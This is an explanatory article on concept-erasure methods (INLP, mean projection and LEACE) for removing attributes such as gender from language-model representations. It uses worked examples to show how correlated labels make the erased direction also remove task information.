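# How Labelled Data Defines What Concept Erasure Removes

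## What is concept erasure, and what do the labels do in it?

Concept erasure is a family of machine learning methods that edit a trained model's internal representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept, such as gender or part of speech, from them. Researchers use it for fairness, to keep decisions from depending on a protected attribute, and for interpretability, to see how the model's behaviour changes when a concept is deleted. The idea became popular in 2016, when Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues built a "gender subspace" from differences such as the vector for *he* minus the vector for *she*, and subtracted it from the vectors of other words. Most later methods use labelled data to learn what to subtract.

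Concept erasure is now usually tested on a collection of online biographies. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which states the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. They used the pronouns to label each person's gender. Their simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons, in test data where women made up 14.6% of surgeons.

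Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed such gaps but did not remove gender from the text. On a sample balanced by occupation and gender, a neural network still predicted the subject's gender correctly 68.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Too many ordinary words correlate with gender to delete them all, so it is appealing to edit the vector that the model computes from the text instead of the text itself.

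### Directions and probes

A representation, written X, is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input. BERT, the language model in many of these experiments, computes 768 numbers per biography in its standard version, but two are enough to show the mechanics. Suppose a model places a female nurse at (1, 2), a male nurse at (1, 0), a female surgeon at (−1, 0) and a male surgeon at (−1, −2). The first number carries occupation alone. The second mixes occupation with gender: it equals the first number plus one for women and minus one for men. (Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use these four points, without the occupations, to compare erasers.)

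A direction is an arrow in this space, such as (0, 1), which points straight up. A subspace is the set of points reachable by scaling and adding one or more directions. Projecting a direction out of a vector means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along that direction. For example, (1, 2) extends 2 units along (0, 1), so projecting out (0, 1) leaves (1, 0).

The concept label Z is the recorded value that represents the concept, here 1 for women and 0 for men. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict Z from X, and a linear probe uses a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. A linear probe can predict Z correctly for all four biographies, because the second coordinate minus the first is +1 for each woman and −1 for each man.

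The cross-covariance of X and Z records how each coordinate varies together with the label. When Z is 0 or 1 it is just a rescaled difference of group means:

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of examples labelled 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors of the two groups. The women's mean is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1). They differ by (0, 2), so the cross-covariance is (0, 0.5). Its first entry is zero because the first coordinate, taken alone, tells nothing about gender.

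### Linear guardedness

A representation *linearly guards* a label when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when every label group has the same mean representation, or equivalently, when the cross-covariance between the representation and the label is zero. Comparing the group averages is therefore enough to check the condition for every linear predictor.

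For the first half of the proof, suppose all groups share one mean vector. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on any group is at least the loss at its average prediction for that group (Jensen's inequality). Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its output at the group's mean vector. This output is the same for every group, so always guessing it does at least as well as using the predictor. For the other half, suppose the means differ. At the best constant guess under log loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights is minus the cross-covariance. This slope isn't zero, so a small change to the weights can lower the loss.

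The guarantee does not mean that all information about the label is gone. For example, if three women are at 1, one woman is at −3 and four men are at 0 on a single axis, both means are 0, and a logistic probe trained to its optimum returns a constant. Yet ranking people by the raw coordinate places the woman above the man in three of every four woman–man pairs, and the nonlinear rule "is the value 0?" classifies everyone correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that when the means are equal, some linear scores can still be informative as rankings and nonlinear predictors may still recover the label.

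### INLP, mean projection and LEACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. INLP trains a linear probe to predict Z, projects out the direction the probe relies on, and repeats with a fresh probe until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The paper used 300 probes on BERT vectors of the biographies. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap between the sexes in the share of people classified correctly, measured as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

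Mean projection takes one step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compute the mean of each group and project out the direction that joins the two means. The means are then equal, so the theorem applies. They also note that the method is sensitive to outliers, since a few can shift a mean and so change the direction.

Making the means coincide does not settle which edit to use. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) stresses that linear guardedness leaves the transformation undetermined, and many edits satisfy it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one among them with the smallest mean squared change to X:

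r(x) = x − S⁻¹ P S (x − μ)

x is the representation to edit, r(x) is the edited one, and μ is the mean representation in the fitting data. S is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. Multiplying by S rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by S·Cov(X, Z), the cross-covariance after whitening. S⁻¹ undoes the whitening (a pseudoinverse replaces it if the covariance matrix has no inverse). The formula centres and whitens x, finds the part that lies along the label's direction, converts that part back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from x.

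The four biographies show how far the methods can differ on identical labels.

| Biography | Z | X | After mean projection | After LEACE | After two rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | 0 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

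Mean projection and LEACE both subtract along (0, 1), the direction of the line joining the group means. LEACE subtracts less because it accounts for the occupation information that the second coordinate also carries. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection. INLP does worst here. If its probe is the one that separates the groups with the widest margin, the first direction it deletes is (−1, 1). That leaves the women's mean at (0.5, 0.5) and the men's at (−0.5, −0.5), so a second probe can still tell the groups apart better than chance. Deleting that probe's direction removes all the information left in the plane, including occupation.

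On the real biographies, with BERT vectors, Belrose and colleagues deleted a single direction. Profession accuracy went from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.084, although refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158. (Their baseline differs a little from that of the INLP experiment, so the two sets of figures are not a strict race.)

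### Pairs of vectors and labels

All three procedures take the same input, a table of pairs (X, Z). The table doesn't define the concept. A column heading such as "gender" is only for human readers, and the procedures don't use it in their calculations.

The same is true of nonlinear erasers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) expresses each representation as a function of the concept and a second variable that holds everything else worth keeping. Its method takes representations paired with concept values as input, but not the second variable. Its guarantees require the concept and the second variable to be statistically independent, an assumption the paper calls idealized. If they are dependent, the second variable contains information about the concept, so no edit can remove all of that information and still preserve the second variable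 completely.

Two concepts that give the same labels on the fitting data produce the same eraser. Suppose the fitting data held only the female nurse and the male surgeon. The labels for "woman" would be 1 and 0, and so would the labels for "nurse". With either set of labels, the means differ by (2, 4), so mean projection deletes the direction (1, 2). Applying this eraser to all four biographies shrinks the distance between the women's mean and the men's from 2 to about 0.9, and the distance between the nurses' mean and the surgeons' from about 2.8 to about 0.9. Someone who wanted to remove gender has therefore removed a larger share of the occupation difference than of the gender difference, and part of the gender difference remains.

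Real collections are less lopsided. The biographies include women who are surgeons, and only people like them, whose gender and occupation do not follow the majority pattern, make it possible to distinguish the two concepts from the data. When the concepts partly overlap, the erased direction includes part of the correlated feature.

LEACE depends on the fitting set only through the mean, the covariance and the cross-covariance, so even two label columns that disagree on some rows give the same eraser if their group means differ along the same line. Some variants also take a task label W, such as profession, which specifies what to preserve but does not help define the concept.

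### How people supply the target

The plainest way is a set of labelled examples, like the biographies with a recorded gender for each.

A second way is to use proxy words for the concept. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from GloVe word vectors (one vector per word), they had no gender label for most words, so they derived labels from two pronouns. They measured how far each of the 150,000 most common words lies along the direction from *she* to *he*, then labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards each end as female-biased and male-biased, and 7,500 from the middle as neutral. INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two gendered groups apart from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

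The third is contrast pairs, which are inputs meant to differ only in the concept. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used synthetic decision scenarios, including hiring, that varied a person's race or gender, for example through a name or pronoun. They averaged the model's activations over each group and took the difference as the direction to neutralise. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues for using pairs rather than unrelated groups because pairs isolate the concept better, though they can be harder to obtain.

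Whichever route people take, the fitting procedure ends up with vectors sorted into groups.

### Three gaps between the concept and the edit

**From the intended concept to the label.** The gender column in the biographies records whether a text uses *he* or *she*. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this likely self-identified gender, since people often write their own biographies, and they warn that binary labels leave out people who fit neither category. LEACE makes the mean representations of the *he* texts and the *she* texts equal. Whether this removes gender depends on how well the pronoun captures what people mean by "gender", which no theorem about X and Z can establish.

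Even with the labels Z fixed, the erased subspace depends on the erasure procedure. To remove gender from word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed one mean projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of projections need not match the size of the concept. In its example, a concept occupies exactly one direction, but after a reversible mixing of the coordinates, which loses no information, an iterative eraser of the INLP type removes two directions.

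The means are guaranteed to be equal only on the sample used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues point out that guardedness does not automatically hold on new data. Ravfogel and colleagues list the same limitation for INLP, which assumes that the training data are plentiful and come from the same distribution as the test data. They say this is hard to achieve in practice.

Sometimes an eraser still works on data unlike the data it was fitted on. Karvonen and Marks fitted their directions on the synthetic scenarios and applied them to real résumés, in prompts with realistic company details that had produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between groups. The edit reduced the differences to under 2.5% in every case. It also reduced bias when the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. They ran this test because Nguyen and Tan had found that a subspace for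 racial bias generalised poorly from one prompt template to another.

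## What is removed when the labels are correlated with something else?

An eraser that works from group means also removes part of any feature that tends to accompany the concept. In CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs, beards and neckties occur together almost only in pictures of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that an image model's directions for these two labels are similar, so removing one concept along its direction disturbs the other. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that steering an image generator towards "necktie" also adds facial hair such as a moustache.

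### A worked example

Two coordinates are enough to show the mechanism. Imagine 1,000 biographies, half of them about women and half about nurses, the rest being about men and surgeons. A model represents each one as X = (g, p), where g is +1 for women and −1 for men, and p is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. The concept label Z is 1 for women and the task label W is 1 for nurses. W agrees with Z in 80% of cases, which gives 400 female nurses, 400 male surgeons, 100 male nurses and 100 female surgeons. (Real biographies can be more lopsided: in the version behind *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022), 87% of nurses are women.)

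In this model, gender and profession have separate axes, but the group means differ on both. Women average 1 on the gender coordinate and, because 400 of the 500 are nurses, 0.6 on the profession coordinate. Men average −1 and −0.6. The difference between the means is therefore (2, 1.2), which points about 31 degrees away from the gender axis, towards profession.

To find the LEACE output, write Σ for the covariance matrix of X, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and c for the cross-covariance, which is a quarter of the difference in means: (0.5, 0.3). The overall mean is zero. For a binary label, the LEACE formula then reduces to

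r(x) = x − c (cᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Since c is half the first column of Σ, Σ⁻¹c is (0.5, 0). The numerator is then 0.5g and the denominator 0.25, so LEACE subtracts 2g times c, which is (g, 0.6g):

r(x) = (g, p) − (g, 0.6g) = (0, p − 0.6g)

The best linear guess of p from g is 0.6g, so only the part of profession that gender does not predict is left. The table gives each biography's position on the one axis that remains after each edit.

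| Biography | Number | (g, p) | LEACE | Mean projection | Deleting g alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 400 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 100 | (−1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.37 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 100 | (1, −1) | −1.6 | −1.37 | −1 |
| Male surgeon | 400 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 | −0.34 | −1 |

After LEACE, the women's mean is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the men's is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, so gender is linearly guarded. But anyone who knows a person's profession can still determine their gender from the value that remains, without error. Among nurses, every woman is at 0.4 and every man at 1.6, and among surgeons, every woman is at −1.6 and every man at −0.4. A nonlinear probe can recover gender without being given the profession, because the four values are all different.

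Mean projection gives the same values as LEACE up to scale. It moves each point at a right angle to the line that remains, leaving (p − 0.6g)/1.36 times the vector (−0.6, 1). Positions along that line are the LEACE values divided by about 1.17. LEACE moves the points a little less (a mean squared change of 1.36, against 1.53), but both methods again delete the direction that joins the group means. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that projections which delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions from a linear classifier retrained without regularisation, so the choice between the two methods doesn't matter in that case.

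He and colleagues found a similar remainder in 19,237 hospital chest radiographs. Their task label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the label to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which is used to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. After applying LEACE, they gave classifiers the diagnosis and tested them on pairs of images from new patients. Both images in a pair had the same diagnosis, but only one showed a tube. The classifiers correctly identified that image 77.1% of the time, down from 87.0% before erasure. Most of the remaining information about the tube was nonlinear. For linear classifiers alone, the figure fell from 82.2% to 60.6%, and some of that remainder was estimation error. When the eraser was fitted on the images to be released, a linear classifier was correct only 56.4% of the time among patients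 without a pneumothorax and 53.0% among those with one.

### Deleting only the gender coordinate

Someone who knew the model's axes could simply set g to zero. That leaves profession untouched, and within a profession nothing about gender remains. The edit nevertheless fails the guardedness test. Women now average 0.6 and men −0.6, and guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 80% of the time. (INLP can begin with exactly this edit, but it would go on, because a second probe still beats chance.)

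*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) constructs a similar case with the grammatical number of verbs and concludes that zero remaining information is the wrong definition of success, since it requires deleting every correlated feature too. Whether that conclusion holds depends on the purpose of the edit. A researcher who wants to know what the model does without its gender axis should prefer (0, p). That edit is unsuitable for a hospital or employer that shares vectors and wants nobody to infer gender from them, because gender can be inferred from the profession that remains.

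The two goals stop conflicting when gender and profession are independent. With 250 biographies in each of the four combinations, women and men have the same average profession, so their means differ by (2, 0) and the tilt disappears. LEACE and mean projection then both return (0, p), and gender can't be read from the result, either overall or within each profession.

The tilt grows steadily between these cases. If k is the correlation between the two labels (0.6 in the example), the means differ by (2, 2k) and LEACE returns (0, p − kg).

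| Cases where W agrees with Z | k | Gender gap left within a profession | Gap left between the professions' means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.82 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.38 |

Before the edit, women and men in the same profession are 2 apart on the gender coordinate, and the professions are 2 apart on the profession coordinate. The more strongly gender and profession are correlated, the more of the profession difference LEACE removes and the less it narrows the gap between women and men in the same profession. When gender and profession agree in 95% of cases, LEACE removes most of the profession difference, even though gender was the target.

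Experiments that vary the correlation confirm that erasure can remove information useful for the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* resampled the biographies to vary the correlation between being a professor and being male. As the correlation grew, LEACE removed a significant part of the covariance between the representation and the profession label.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a comparable test of a nonlinear eraser on social media posts, where the task was sentiment and the erased concept was race, as indicated by dialect. One sample had the same 80% pattern as the worked example, with 80% of the happy posts in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. Greater skew made it harder to remove race while keeping sentiment. The experimenters created this association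 by sampling, but an eraser cannot distinguish a sampling accident from a real regularity.

Probes are less sensitive to moderate correlation than a difference of means. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and oversampled chosen combinations, such as positive sentiment with science, to make the concepts correlate. Their probes' scores tracked the true labels about equally well until the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5, and less well after that. A probe can tolerate moderate correlation because its weights are fitted jointly, so in the worked example it can ignore p once it uses g. A difference of means treats each coordinate separately, so even a weak correlation changes its direction.

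### Splitting the cross-covariance

In a real model nobody can read the tilt off two neat axes. If the data include a task label, however, the law of total covariance separates the part of the cross-covariance that runs through the task, as He and colleagues show:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here q is the share of nurses. The vector c₁ is the cross-covariance of X and Z among nurses, and c₀ is the same among surgeons. The shares of women among nurses and surgeons are r₁ and r₀, and the mean representations of the two professions are m₁ and m₀, in the same order.

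The terms with c₀ and c₁ average the differences between women and men who share a profession. The last term comes from the task. It is large when the professions differ both in their share of women and in their representations, and it is zero if either difference is zero. The same law applies to more than two professions, where the cross-covariance is the average covariance within professions plus the covariance across professions between the mean representation and the share of women.

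In the worked example, both c₀ and c₁ are (0.32, 0), since everyone in a profession has the same p. The professions' means differ by (1.2, 2) and their shares of women by 0.6, so the last term is 0.25 × 0.6 × (1.2, 2) = (0.18, 0.30). The sum is (0.5, 0.3), as before. The last term supplies all of the profession coordinate and, because nurses are mostly women, 0.18 of the gender coordinate.

The same identity explains why LEACE leaves male nurses further from the surgeons than female nurses are. Before the edit, p had no gender difference within a profession. Afterwards the professions' means are still 1.28 apart, so the task term for the remaining coordinate is 0.25 × 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.192. The total must be zero, so the part within professions must be −0.192, which LEACE achieves by placing the men in each profession 1.2 above the women. He and colleagues prove that the part within task groups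 cannot also be zero when the labels are associated and the groups keep different means, and they propose an eraser that removes only that part.

The part c₀ isn't purely gender either. If female surgeons work more often in paediatrics and male surgeons in orthopaedics, but W records only "surgeon", then c₀ includes the difference between the specialties along with gender. The split separates out only what the recorded task explains, so every other correlated feature stays in c₀.

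### Balancing the fitting data

If the tilt comes from unequal counts, one remedy is to change them before fitting the eraser. Equal numbers of women and men are not enough, since the worked example has 500 of each and still has the tilt. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained concept directions on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and found that the directions often classified accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

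What has to change is the association between the two labels. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, describe joint balancing, which gives each example the weight

P(W) P(Z) / P(W, Z)

Each data point's weight is the frequency its combination of labels would have if the labels were independent, divided by the frequency it actually has. In the example, a female nurse gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and a male nurse gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Each combination then counts for a quarter of the total, the weighted means differ by (2, 0), and LEACE removes only the gender axis.

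*Balancing out Bias* (2021), which concerns the training of classifiers, weights each example by the inverse frequency of its combination of labels. Here this gives the same result as joint balancing, because both labels are already balanced. When the labels are unbalanced, inverse-frequency weights give every combination the same total weight, while joint balancing keeps each label's own frequency and removes only the association. The paper's alternative is to down-sample every combination to the size of the smallest, which would leave 400 of the 1,000 biographies, 100 of each kind. Weighting keeps them all, but the 200 people who break the pattern now have half the total weight, so the estimated means are about as precise as those from 640 equally weighted people.

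Balancing also limits the eraser's guarantee to the balanced population, the only one where the two genders' means are equal after erasure. On the original 1,000 biographies, the eraser fitted to balanced data returns (0, p), and anyone can still guess gender correctly from p 80% of the time. This is the right result for a researcher who wants to delete the gender axis, but not for one who needs guardedness in the original population.

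Balancing the data by reweighting or down-sampling requires examples of every combination of labels. If the data contain no male nurses, reweighting cannot add them. A couple of counterexamples are enough in theory to separate two concepts, as Mueller and colleagues note, but an average over so few people is unreliable. Only 170 of the chest radiographs show a tube without a pneumothorax, so down-sampling all four combinations to that size would leave 680 images for estimating vectors of 768 numbers. The number of combinations also multiplies with each added feature. Two genders and 28 occupations make 56 combinations, and one more two-valued feature makes 112.

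Balancing also requires a label for every correlated feature. The example could have a third coordinate for the length of the biography, +1 for long and −1 for short, which agrees with gender in 70% of cases, whatever the profession. Balancing gender against profession would remove the tilt towards profession, but the means would then differ by (2, 0, 0.8), so the eraser would delete part of the length coordinate.

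Schrouff and colleagues showed this failure with networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. A band of coloured noise at the top of each image was strongly associated with the answer. Without balancing, accuracy on images free of that association was 71.7% overall and 38.0% in the worst combination of digit and colour. Joint balancing raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%, and the colour could no longer be decoded from the network's representation. When they added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the answer, and balanced only the colour, accuracy was 64.7% overall and 55.5% in the worst group. When the colour depended jointly on the digit and the other factor, balancing failed because reweighting cannot separate two influences that the input merges into one feature, and accuracy in the worst group was zero.

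These experiments trained networks, and an eraser fitted to a frozen model could give different results. Even so, the CelebA result is a reason not to assume that balancing two labels removes their correlations with everything else. About half of the women in the photographs have blond hair, compared with about 7% of the men. Training a hair-colour classifier on a jointly balanced sample raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%. Gender could still be decoded from the classifier's representation with a score of 0.709, compared with 0.868 for the unbalanced model and about 0.5 for chance. Schrouff and colleagues found no major correlation with any other labelled attribute in the balanced data, and suspect that the cause is several small correlations or an unlabelled attribute.

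## Does the erased direction depend on how it is learned from the labels?

The erased direction does depend on how it is learned, sometimes heavily. Suppose INLP is run on the 1,000 biographies, with a gender coordinate g, a profession coordinate p and labels that agree for 80% of people. If the first probe is the one with the widest margin, it uses g alone, and INLP deletes g. The second probe has only p left, so it classifies nurses as women and surgeons as men. This is right 80% of the time, so INLP deletes p too and nothing remains. LEACE, fitted to the same labels, leaves p − 0.6g, which is positive for every nurse and negative for every surgeon. A linear classifier can therefore still identify everyone's profession after LEACE, but can only guess after INLP.

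Even the first probe's direction depends on a setting that has nothing to do with gender. People usually train probes with a penalty on large weights. For a probe that minimises the mean squared error plus λ times its squared weights (ridge regression), the weights on g and p are proportional to

(0.64 + λ, 0.6λ)

Without a penalty, the probe gives profession no weight. At a penalty strength of λ = 1, its direction is about 20 degrees from the gender axis, towards profession. As λ grows, it approaches (1, 0.6), the direction of the difference in means, which is 31 degrees from the gender axis.

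### Why a probe uses task features

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that INLP's probes can use task features even when those features can't improve accuracy. They assumed a representation that splits neatly into concept features and task features, where the concept features alone separate the two label groups perfectly.

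Consider the examples closest to the boundary of the maximum-margin probe that uses only concept features. If the task features also separate those few examples by concept label, then by their lemma the maximum-margin probe on the full representation gives the task features some weight.

We can see why by turning the weight vector by a small angle θ towards the task features while keeping its length fixed. The closest examples lose a fraction of about θ²/2 of their margin but gain an amount proportional to θ, which is larger when θ is small enough. The other examples start further from the boundary, so a small enough turn can't bring them inside the old margin. The condition is also necessary when the concept occupies a single coordinate.

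The 1,000 biographies don't meet this condition, because everyone is equally far from the boundary, including the male nurses and female surgeons. Suppose those 200 people write about their gender more plainly, so that the model places the female surgeons at (3, −1) and the male nurses at (−3, 1). The closest examples are now the female nurses at (1, 1) and the male surgeons at (−1, −1), and p also separates them. The maximum-margin probe weights g and p equally, which widens the margin from 1 to about 1.41 while accuracy stays at 100%.

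Projecting out that direction moves all 800 female nurses and male surgeons to (0, 0), where no classifier can tell the two professions apart. The difference in means for the same data is (2.8, 1.2), which is 23 degrees from the gender axis instead of 45. After projecting out this difference instead, a linear classifier can still identify everyone's profession.

Kumar and colleagues then proved that if INLP's probe uses both concept and task features, the first projection mixes them, so the edited task features depend partly on the concept. Later projections cannot reverse this, because each projection permanently discards a direction. If the probe uses only task features, which they consider very unlikely, the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. Each projection along a new direction also shortens the vectors, and enough of them can reduce the representation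 to zero.

Their illustration also uses gender and profession. A classifier that uses only the profession coordinate is fair in that it treats women and men alike. One slanted projection makes it unfair, because two people with the same profession but different genders can then land on opposite sides of its boundary.

### The experiments on classifiers that ignore the concept

The theorem assumes maximum-margin probes and neatly separated features, which real models may not have. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested INLP on four datasets without these assumptions.

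| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | The author's race, inferred from words and location |
| Synthetic text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | The sentence's length |

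For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on examples with only one value of the concept, such as sentences without negation words. Negation can't help predict contradiction in that sample, so the classifier shouldn't learn to use it. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP on data where the task label and the concept label agreed in at least 50% of cases, with 50% meaning no association. Since the classifier didn't use the concept, removing only the concept should not have changed its accuracy.

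On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every level of agreement above 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, it fell to chance at every level, including 50%, and did so faster when agreement was higher. The vectors shrank, but not to zero, probably because features unrelated to the concept remained.

When the concept and task labels were not associated, probes on the real datasets predicted the concept no better than chance, which suggests that the representation contained almost no information about it. When the labels agreed more often, the probes succeeded by using task features, and INLP removed those features.

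Retraining the task classifier after each projection reduced the damage, but on all three datasets in that test, accuracy still fell by more than 20% once agreement passed 80%. Ravfogel and colleagues had already reported a similar but smaller drop when they introduced INLP and retrained the last layer of a sentiment classifier after erasing race. Accuracy fell from 76% to 75% when race and sentiment were unassociated, but from 84% to 67% when they agreed in 80% of cases. Erasure also narrowed the gap between the races in the share of tweets classified correctly, from 0.45 to 0.15.

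Trying to fix this by stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy begins to drop can leave the classifier more reliant on the concept than it was before the edit. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the synthetic text, where they could change a sentence's length and leave the rest alone. The classifier ignored length before the edit. At 80% agreement, when accuracy first dropped, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, or about 10 with retraining.

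Real text rarely allows such a clean change, so they proposed a *spuriousness score*:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on the examples that break the usual pattern, such as female surgeons and male nurses. A* is the accuracy on the same examples of a clean classifier, meaning one trained not to use the concept. If A is 60% and A* is 90%, the score is 0.33. On noisy versions of the synthetic text, the score correlated at 0.83 and 0.95 with the direct measurement. Oddly, a classifier that is more accurate than the clean one on these examples also gets a positive score.

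They also recommend a simpler check, which is to apply the removal method to a classifier that doesn't use the concept and see whether the classifier uses it afterwards. INLP failed this check, as did adversarial removal, which trains the model and a probe against each other until the probe can no longer predict the concept. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal made classifiers that had ignored negation start to use it.

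These results matter for *amnesic probing*, in which researchers delete a property from a model and treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using it. INLP produced such drops in classifiers that had never used the property.

### Filters and patterns

Probe weights and mean differences measure different things. The weights, called a *filter*, combine the coordinates to best predict the label. The *pattern* is how much each coordinate changes, on average, when the label changes, which for a binary label is the difference between the group means. If Σ is the covariance matrix of X and c is the cross-covariance between X and the label, the least-squares filter points along Σ⁻¹c and the pattern points along c.

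In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction from neuroimaging to concept activation vectors, which are directions in an image model's activations that point from images without a concept to images with it. In their toy experiments, the concept shifts only the first of two coordinates. They then add a *distractor*, which is variation unrelated to the label that moves both coordinates together.

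Suppose the concept shifts the first coordinate by 1, each coordinate has independent noise of variance 0.5, and the distractor has variance 1 along the diagonal. The pattern is still (1, 0), because the distractor averages out in both groups. The filter is (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the pattern. The negative weight improves prediction because the distractor shifts both coordinates equally, so subtracting half the second coordinate from the first cancels part of the distractor's effect.

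The right direction to delete for erasure here is the pattern, not the filter. Projecting out the pattern makes the group means equal in one step and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. Projecting out the filter leaves the means differing by (0.2, 0.4), so a second probe can still predict the label about 57% of the time, and deleting that probe's direction as well removes everything left in the plane. In general, a single orthogonal projection makes two different means equal only if it deletes the direction of the line joining them. A probe that maximises accuracy or margin usually points in a different direction, which is why INLP has to iterate.

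The learned direction also depends on the units of the features. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the concept's coordinate by 1,000, the pattern's entry for that coordinate grew 1,000-fold, and the weight in an unpenalised logistic probe shrank 1,000-fold. Rescaling the features before training reduces this problem, but they note that people often skip it.

They also tested image models with known artificial concepts, including a timestamp pasted onto photographs of skin lesions. They compared each direction with how the activations actually changed when the concept was added. The pattern was closer to the true change at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on all three datasets, while the filter separated the images better. They then fine-tuned the network not to rely on the timestamp. The share of its attribution that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26%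 with the pattern, but only to 55% with the filter from a support vector machine (a maximum-margin classifier). In another network, ResNet-18, that share was almost the same with either direction (28% and 29%), but accuracy on images with the timestamp added was 73% with the pattern and 59% with the filter. On images without it, the filter did better, at 82% against 76%.

The pattern's advantage depends on the distractor being unrelated to the label. In the biographies, where profession is correlated with gender, the unpenalised filter lies on the gender axis instead of the pattern, so neither kind of direction is always the gender direction.

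For a binary label, the erasers combine filters and patterns differently. Each uses a set of weights to measure how much of the concept is in x, then subtracts a multiple of a vector.

| Eraser | Weights that measure the concept | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | Filter | Filter |
| Mean projection | Pattern | Pattern |
| LEACE | Filter | Pattern |

Mean projection and LEACE don't train a probe, so there is no penalty or stopping rule to choose. The lemma about maximum-margin probes doesn't apply to them, and for a binary label they delete one direction instead of dozens. But the pattern still includes every feature correlated with the label, however easy the concept is to separate.

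LEACE doesn't fully pass the check with a clean classifier either. In the worked example, a classifier that reads only p scores all nurses alike before the edit, but scores male nurses higher than female nurses afterwards. Its decisions are the same, but its confidence now depends on gender. (Erasers that use task labels can avoid some of this.)

### Mean projection compared with INLP

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection on the GloVe word vectors hid gender from a linear classifier about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. A small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP, so the extra rounds did not hide gender any better.

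INLP changed the rest of the space more than mean projection did. Among the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words, mean projection replaced 8 out of 120 and INLP replaced 43. For 22 given names, mean projection replaced 24 out of 66 neighbours and INLP replaced 56, and most of INLP's replacements weren't regularly spelled names.

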